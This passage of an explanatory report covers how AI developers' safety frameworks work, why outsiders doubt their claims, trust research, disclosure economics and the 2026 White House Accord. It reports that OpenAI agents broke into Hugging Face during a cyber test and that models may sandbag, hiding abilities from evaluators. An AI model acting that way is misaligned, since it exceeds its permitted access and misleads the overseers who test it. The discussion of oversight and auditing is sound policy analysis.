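# Developer safety frameworks and third-party review: when outsiders can believe an AI company's safety claims

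## What developer safety frameworks are and why outsiders doubt them

A developer safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out in advance how dangerous its models may become before it must add protections or stop. These frameworks cover large dangers, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up the building of further AI systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own rules, runs the tests, keeps the results and announces the verdict, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe enough has to start from the company's announcement.

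METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic issued its first version on 19 September of that year, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI followed in December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to test their models for severe risks, reduce those risks and publish a framework for both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the other signatories did, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. The updated edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies with a framework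 as of December 2025: the original three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories had none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

Publishing a framework is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers (those building the most capable models) to write, publish and follow one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to submit one to the EU's AI Office. In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet specific regulatory obligations. Both the California law and the European code still let each developer define its own thresholds, though under the code these should be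 measurable.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have four parts. Thresholds are levels of capability or risk at which the company commits to stronger protections. Tests establish whether a model has reached those levels. Safeguards are the protections themselves, such as securing the model's files against theft and blocking dangerous requests. Governance rules specify who makes decisions. Some parts are more common than others. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve companies described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development.

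OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is specific enough to follow from test to decision. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, equipped with tools and without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

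Testing begins with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations. The scores alone do not settle the decision, because the group also uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment".

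If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the protections against each route, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

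In 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. It then gathered more evidence, according to Cybersecurity360's *Zero-day, exploit e sandbox*: a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, an in-house benchmark of twenty recently disclosed flaws, and internal trials in which Astra found new flaws in well-protected software and exploited them. Only the trials bear directly on the zero-day part of the definition, and it was up to OpenAI to judge whether they covered "many" critical systems. On 1 September it declared the threshold met in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also judged its safeguards sufficient for release, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity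 threshold*. Two days later it released the model with strengthened protections, which it outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026).

A reader with only the 2025 framework could follow the steps that led to the verdict but had no standard for checking the judgement that the safeguards were good enough. Under that framework, a Critical finding halts further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which had yet to be written. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document on 18 August, while the Astra decision was still open.

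### What the developer controls

Under its safety framework, OpenAI defines the hazard, selects the tests and the scores that count as a warning, and controls how the results are reported, and its own leadership makes the final decision. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms and, since 2025, political persuasion under other policies. Outside organisations test a model's capabilities "if we deem" that a deployment warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for each major deployment, but it may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

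Inside the company, any employee can report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of the test results, subject to limits on sensitive information, and the board committee can press the leadership on its decisions. These checks may work well, but outsiders mostly cannot see whether they do.

Loose wording like OpenAI's is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and the documents often did not make clear who made the final decision or had a veto. Seven of the twelve frameworks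 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding for a young field, as the study acknowledges. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so the immaturity of the science alone can't easily explain the low scores. For outsiders, the vagueness matters more than the scores, because if a company has promised only to consider pausing, nobody can later establish that it broke the promise.

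### Why use does not settle the question

A buyer can test a phone maker's claim about battery life by charging the phone and seeing how long it lasts, but using an AI model gives no comparable check on its safety. A customer could work with Astra every day for a year without learning whether its safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, because the year would be uneventful either way. The people harmed by a failure may also never have been customers.

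A company also cannot publish all its evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding some of it: malicious actors could use it, and some of it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Both reasons are sound, but they also cover much that a company might prefer to hide for worse reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

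Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get that chance, since some of the harms could be irreversible or global, and new capabilities may arrive before anyone has built safeguards for them. A developer can also report its test results honestly and still be wrong, because a model might conceal a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI accepts part of this difficulty and treats any single measurement of a model's capability as a lower bound on what users may later get out of it.

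### What different outside reviews can establish

The usual remedy is third-party review, meaning any assessment by a body outside the company. The term covers several kinds of work that support quite different conclusions.

In capability testing, outsiders examine what a model can do or try to break its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes reviewers who repeat or check the company's own tests from reviewers who bring their own methods. Repeating a test can expose a scoring error or a result that depends on the wording of a prompt, but it requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, which the Forum admits is often difficult to achieve. New methods can reveal a danger the company never looked for. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. When attacks fail, there may still be a weakness that other testers,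 or the same testers with more time or access, would find.

In a compliance review, a reviewer checks whether the company followed its own framework. At OpenAI, for instance, a reviewer could check whether the Safety Advisory Group received a Capabilities Report before a launch and whether the leadership overrode its advice. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues observe that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A clean result doesn't show that the framework is good, because a company can comply fully with undemanding rules.

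An audit goes further and checks the company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At the lowest of their four levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models and so have an interest in more auditing, but here they are acknowledging a limit of their own work.

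An incident investigation can begin only after somebody has noticed a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, documented the incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that METR investigates such cases by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. This can refute a claim that containment worked, and it may reveal whether a fault was isolated or widespread.

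In embedded evaluation, outside reviewers work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff, so they can examine how it trains and uses unreleased models and how it makes decisions. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements fall short of what its chief executive had pledged.

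METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company states how dangerous it judges its models to be. The main question in such reviews is whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, has been able to request these reviews and has had to approve the reviewers.

METR comes up repeatedly because the field is small. It proposed safety frameworks, keeps the public list of them, reviews risk reports, investigates incidents and now works inside Anthropic. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the evaluators' science and about their independence.

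### Credibility and public trust

Credibility is easy to confuse with public trust. Credibility is how much a claim should raise a reasonable outsider's confidence, given who makes it and what they could have hidden. Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a company or an industry, whether or not that trust is deserved. OpenAI says its accountability measures are meant to let the public, governments and other companies "trust in our adherence to this policy", which could mean either.

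Public trust in a company's safety claim can differ from how much belief the claim deserves. If auditors with full access had examined Astra's safeguards before its release and found that they held, OpenAI's claim would have deserved more belief. But someone who had spent the summer reading about the Hugging Face break-in might have trusted the AI industry no more than before. If OpenAI had instead commissioned no audit and run a reassuring advertising campaign, public trust might have risen without any new evidence. Brundage and colleagues aim for "well-calibrated trust", in which trust rises and falls with the evidence.

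Some of a company's safety statements are also more credible than others. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it delayed parts of the model's development and limited access to its cyber capabilities. Accepting that burden makes the declaration more credible, though less than it might, because calling a model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. The statement that the safeguards were sufficient cleared the way for release, so it is the one outsiders have most reason to want checked. There are three main views of how to do this. The first is that developers can make their claims credible by publishing their rules and results in enough detail for others to catch their mistakes. The second is that independent private reviewers should examine the confidential evidence and report what they find. The third is that neither is enough unless public authorities require the review and supervise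 the reviewers.

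## How trust in a hazardous industry forms and erodes

All three views assume that outsiders who receive better evidence will change their minds. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the early 1990s, mostly by asking people how a piece of news would affect their trust in nuclear plants, food regulators or drug companies. These studies describe how public trust changes, whereas credibility concerns how much a report should change a reasonable person's mind. Working that out takes some probability and economics.

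People who live near a nuclear plant neither run nor inspect it, and people affected by AI are in much the same position. According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, trust becomes especially important under these conditions because people exposed to a hazard depend on whoever controls it to keep it within safe limits.

### Why bad news outweighs good news

In April 1992 Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, asked 103 people how much each of 45 invented news events at a fictitious nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. They rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the data record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Bad events moved trust much more than good ones. Slovic concluded from this, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), that trust is much easier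 to destroy than to create, which researchers now call the asymmetry principle.

Slovic had reported only the share of people who gave the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe a re-analysis of every answer in which the asymmetry remained. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad events lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good events raised it by 3.07.

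Individual events differed from these averages in ways that matter for choosing between kinds of outside review. Falsified records and drunken employees damaged trust most. Among the good events, a local board with authority to close the plant raised trust most, and a government inspector on site also ranked high. A year without problems, compliance with regulations and no evidence of withheld information all ranked near the bottom. Respondents gave more credit for handing power to outsiders than for a clean record. But they were reacting to one-line descriptions of an imaginary plant, which is weak evidence of how they would react to a real one.

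Slovic's explanation is that bad events, such as an accident or a lie, tend to be specific and easy to notice, while good ones are often indistinct. For example, it is unclear how many positive events a plant produces by operating safely for one day. People also pay more attention to bad news, and the media may report more of it. Distrust can then sustain itself, because distrustful people avoid contact that might change their minds.

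The same pattern appears among people who know a hazard firsthand. Conchie and Burns, in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work. A lack of open communication lowered the nurses' trust in risk management more than open communication raised it.

Distrust can also make a hazard seem more dangerous. For *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues wrote fictional news stories about a local hazard. Readers judged the risk to be greater when the story described a distrustful, contentious public meeting than when it described a calm one.

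### How prior attitudes shape the reading of news

Most people in these early studies probably already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about a plant was both negative and what they expected to hear. The asymmetry might have arisen because people give more weight to bad news, or because they more readily accept news that fits their existing opinion.

Eiser and White report an experiment that separates the two. They told participants that the same six good and six bad events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but for pharmaceuticals, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. The same team found a similar reversal with food additives in *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003). Bad news about food colourings had the larger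 effect only among people who already disliked colourings, and good news about vitamins tended to have the larger effect.

In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people's responses to news about the nuclear industry depended on how much they already trusted it. Good news about plant managers raised trust mainly among people who already trusted them, and distrustful people found bad news more informative.

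The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 provides a check on these hypothetical accidents. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed attitudes to nuclear power among people living about 16 kilometres from a plant shortly before the disaster, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and a person's earlier view was still a good predictor of their later one.

In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm opinions for or against it interpreted events in line with those opinions, while those in the middle gave more weight to bad news than to good news. If the same holds for AI, a scandal would reduce trust mainly among people who have not made up their minds, and a reassuring report would mainly please people who were already reassured.

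White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, compared how general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff, and single events affect trust. In their second study, on a scale from −3 to +3, a good policy raised trust in nuclear managers by 1.69 points and a good event by only 0.83. A bad policy lowered trust by 1.68 points and a bad event by 1.55, so good and bad policies changed trust by almost the same amount. Eiser and White conclude that managers who want trust should describe rules that constrain their conduct over time rather than single successes. A safety framework is a policy in this sense, but the participants read about policies already in force, and a promise to "consider" a pause constrains a company very little.

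Eiser and White also studied how mistakes affect trust, using four terms from signal detection theory. A manager can correctly report a danger (a hit), correctly report safety (an all-clear), warn of a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or overlook a real one (a miss). They described each outcome at a nuclear plant in two versions, one in which the managers told the public and one in which they were less open. Trust fell most after a miss that managers had covered up. It fell much less when managers admitted that they had ignored signs of corrosion and caused a toxic leak. Openly admitting a false alarm raised trust, and by more than openly reporting a hit.

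These results are preliminary and cover only single incidents; a tenth false alarm would presumably not have the same effect as the first. A related experiment found that a doctor's mistake lowered trust both in that doctor and in doctors generally. If the same pattern holds for AI, a careful developer would lose some public trust whenever a careless one failed, so it would have reason to care how its rivals are checked.

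### Trust in motives and confidence in performance

A person might believe that a company is competent and still suspect its intentions, or the reverse. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, who study trust in risk management, built a model around this difference, in which trust rests on a judgement that the other party shares one's values and confidence rests on evidence about performance. Earle (2010) adds in *Trust in Risk Management* that confidence can come from past behaviour or from constraints on future behaviour. Laws, inspections and audits constrain a company, so they can increase confidence without persuading anybody that the company means well.

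Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested whether values and performance have separate effects on trust. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from 32 activities, such as rock climbing or working in a mine, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures were typically off by about 5 per cent and the other's by about 20 per cent. The students saw the correct answer after each of the first 16 estimates, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate, but they got no feedback on the last 16. The researchers also showed them each adviser's photograph and answers to five questions about values, which either matched the student's own answers or contradicted all of them.

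The students relied more on advisers who had been accurate and on advisers who shared their values, and the two effects were additive. Advisers of the student's own sex and age group also had more influence, although neither trait was related to the accuracy of the advice.

Outsiders get little feedback on whether an AI company's safeguards would stop a catastrophe, so they have little basis for confidence. They may instead judge the company by whether they like its leaders or its politics. Earle and Siegrist, in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, conclude that how closely trust tracks perceived risk depends mainly on how morally important people consider an issue and how much they feel they know about it. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* notes that, in the model, trust in values also influences confidence, so people who dislike a company may judge its performance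 record more harshly.

The evidence for this is uneven. Researchers have struggled to measure trust and confidence separately, a difficulty Siegrist discusses in a note, *Trust and Confidence* (2010). *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a later review, points out that most studies are surveys, which give limited evidence of cause and effect, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked.

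### Why more trust is the wrong aim

None of these experiments tested whether the managers deserved the trust they gained. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that is the question that matters, and argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". People can trust too much, as those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did, or too little, as parents did when they refused the measles vaccine for their children.

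O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* explains why trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust. A pollster can ask people whom they trust, but untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a deception that anyone can detect will fail. Outsiders therefore need indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, and audit is one way to produce it.

O'Neill says that audit and other systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence that helps them decide whom to believe. A system can do the first and fail at the second. A long technical report may keep a company honest while giving most readers nothing they can use. A rating simple enough for everyone to understand may rest on assumptions that the evidence doesn't support, as when school league tables treat exam grades in different subjects as equivalent.

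O'Neill also observes that public trust in Britain and elsewhere declined over the same decades in which governments and professions expanded accountability. The timing alone doesn't show that accountability caused the decline. She accepts that real malpractice explains some of it. Closer scrutiny would also expose more failures, each of which damages trust more than a good report repairs it. Still, her observation is a reason not to assume that more auditing will increase public trust.

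### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what separates a credible report from a reassuring one. An outsider starts with some belief that a model is safe, expressed as odds, and then sees a favourable report:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(favourable report if safe) / P(favourable report if unsafe)

The fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence, which is how much more likely the favourable report is if the model is safe than if it is not. If a company would publish the same reassurance whether or not the model is safe, the fraction is 1 and the report should not change anyone's mind, however detailed it is.

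Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a model is safe, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Because the developer chooses the tests and wants to release the model, it would issue a favourable report on a safe model 95 per cent of the time and on an unsafe one 80 per cent of the time. A favourable report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, raising them to 1.78, a probability of about 64 per cent. If an outside reviewer would pass a safe model 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one only 20 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the original odds by 4.5, raising them to 6.75, a probability of about 87 per cent.

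| Invented example, starting from 60% | Favourable if safe | Favourable if unsafe | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| Outside review | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |

The reviewer in this example is more likely than the developer to fail a safe model by mistake, but its approval is still much stronger evidence of safety, only because it rarely approves an unsafe model. If outsiders suspected that the reviewer would pass half of all unsafe models, perhaps because it wanted to be hired again, its approval would raise their confidence in a model's safety to only 73 per cent.

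The developer's row also suggests that some of Slovic's asymmetry may be reasonable. A favourable report raises belief that the model is safe by 4 points, while an unfavourable one lowers it by 33, because everyone expected the company to declare its model safe and an admission of danger would be a surprise. A person who reacts more strongly to bad news from a nuclear plant may be reasoning the same way.

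Two people can also apply the formula correctly to the same report and still disagree. Someone who began 20 per cent confident that the model was safe would be only 53 per cent confident after the favourable outside review. A person who thinks the company is dishonest will assume that it would have issued a favourable report whether or not the model was safe, so the report will hardly change their confidence.

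### How physicians discount a sponsor's evidence

Experts discount evidence according to its source. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied each trial's rigour (high, medium or low) and its funding statement, which named a drug company, named the US National Institutes of Health, or was absent.

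The odds that the physicians would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one. But they were less willing to prescribe when industry had funded the trial, whatever its rigour, and the odds were roughly half those for a government-funded trial of the same quality.

In an editorial published alongside the study, Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that physicians should judge a trial on its merits. He had a point about equally rigorous trials, since the sponsor's name doesn't change how researchers ran them. But a physician sees only the trial that the company published. The company may have run three others and withheld the results, which would make a favourable published result more likely for a useless drug than the summary suggests. It can therefore be sensible for physicians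 to discount company-funded trials, though the experiment can't show whether they discounted them by the right amount. Honest companies' trials are discounted too, which gives those companies a reason to want someone else to vouch for their evidence.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately showed why a company might publish even its poor results when no law requires it. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally common, and a developer can publish its score or stay silent but cannot fake it. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume each developer had the average score, 50, so a developer with a score of 90 would do better by publishing. Once the high scorers have published, the average among the silent developers falls, so those just above the new average publish too. This continues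 until only the worst developers have nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders can then assume that any developer that stays silent is one of them.

The argument holds only if outsiders know that the evidence exists, can verify what the company publishes, and draw the right conclusion from silence, and if publication costs nothing. Ronald Dye dropped the first condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some companies have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, a company with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one of them.

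The scores from 0 to 100 show how much this protects. Let q be the chance that a developer has no score. Developers then publish only above a cut-off, which is the value that outsiders assign to a silent developer. As a share of the maximum score, it works out as:

cut-off = √q / (1 + √q)

If a quarter of developers have no score, the cut-off for disclosure is 33. A developer with a score of 20 stays silent, and outsiders treat it as a 33. They also treat a developer that really has no score as a 33, though they would assume 50 if they knew it had none. If only one developer in a hundred has no score, the cut-off drops to 9 and developers disclose almost every bad result.

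AI developers are usually in Dye's situation. Outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran, so they cannot tell whether an unreported test went badly or was never run. Requiring developers to name their tests in advance would reduce q, and silence about a named test would then suggest a bad result. But Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publication has drawbacks of its own, companies with middling results also have reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's two reasons for withholding evidence, misuse and commercial sensitivity, are drawbacks of this kind. A public list of tests would not remove them, but a reviewer who can see the confidential results might.

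Outsiders also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play the disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with bad numbers often withheld them, and the other players guessed too high when they saw no number. Withholding evidence can therefore benefit the side that holds it, even when the evidence certainly exists.

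### Whether a label raises trust in AI

Most people will never read an auditor's report on an AI system, but they might see a label saying the system has passed an audit. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 others. The survey described low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI, with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, and its effect was larger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but they were less sure it could settle whether the AI worked well.

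*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) tested seals on AI systems in an online experiment. The seals generally had no effect on trust, but they did increase it when participants trusted the institution that issued them. A seal can pass on trust that people already have in its issuer, so it is little use to a new auditing organisation that few people have heard of.

Neither experiment shows that labels help people place trust well. The participants couldn't examine the audit behind the label, and a label from a careless auditor would have looked much the same. To test for O'Neill's intelligent trust, researchers would have to vary the quality of the audits and see whether people believed the good ones more.

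### What people tell pollsters about AI companies

The Pew Research Center, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked roughly 5,400 American adults and 1,000 AI experts how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About six in ten adults and more than half of the experts had little or none. The figures were similar for confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Outside review might therefore not reassure people just because the government required it.

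In a spring 2025 survey of about 3,100 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, around seven in ten said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. About half chose the government and fewer than four in ten chose the companies; respondents could pick more than one. The wording of the question made independence an attractive option and left out who would pay the experts and how much they would be allowed to see.

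Both surveys took place before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so they give a baseline rather than a current reading. They cover only a few years, whereas polls on nuclear power and drug companies go back decades. They also record what people say, which can differ from what they do. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies are irresponsible can still consult a chatbot about their health. In the experiment by Twyman and colleagues, students' actual use of advice separated the good adviser from the bad one more clearly than the ratings they gave afterwards.

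## The view that developers can earn trust by publishing their own rules and results

Most of what the public knows about the risks of advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. People who think this arrangement can earn trust start from the fact that developers know their systems best, because they train the models and test versions that customers never see. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. He was explaining why Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data, so his point supports outside review as much as self-reporting.

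A company can also change its rules as quickly as its technology changes. When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, AI models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, and Anthropic argues that each new ability brought new risks. It calls the policy a "living document" and had issued eight versions by May 2026. It says governments acted slowly on AI safety over the same period.

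Publishing a rule gives employees, customers and journalists something to hold the company to. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons because it needed them to meet its policy's standard for more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the pressure also spreads to rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

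The last argument is that outsiders could not yet give a better verdict. Anthropic says the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An independent reviewer would face the same problem. However, when tests are inconclusive, more depends on judgement, and a company that wants to release its model has an interest in the outcome.

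Few people hold this view without qualification. Even Amodei now proposes legislation that would include outside testing and auditing. The White House stated the view with the fewest qualifications.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump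 and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text.

The signatories pledged four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

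None of the Accord's measures has legal force, though the text says it may one day make sense to turn them into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent shift away from that approach.

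Zuckerberg wrote that the controls and audits "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended, but that depends on what people get to see. Under the four pledges, the external auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. Such an audit could make a company safer, since directors may act on a bad report. But outsiders learn very little from it, because the company could announce that it had completed its audit whether the report was clean or alarming.

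The Accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and receive a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about auditors, but the omissions she describes are plain from the Accord's text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also sets no common testing method.

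The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance by then. These deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors will start work before the companies have to settle the minimum standards.

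### From a promise to pause to public goals

Anthropic's policy has the longest record of what happens to a developer's published promise. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if it could not yet apply the safeguards that a threshold required. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

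Some of the early revisions corrected real faults. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of times it had broken its own rules. For instance, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. No outsider had forced it to disclose the lapses, and few could have discovered them.

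Other revisions weakened Anthropic's commitments. According to Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by March 2025 Anthropic had removed its promise to plan and budget for a pause, a promise no other company had made. In May 2025 it narrowed its stricter security standard, ASL-3, to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models that month.

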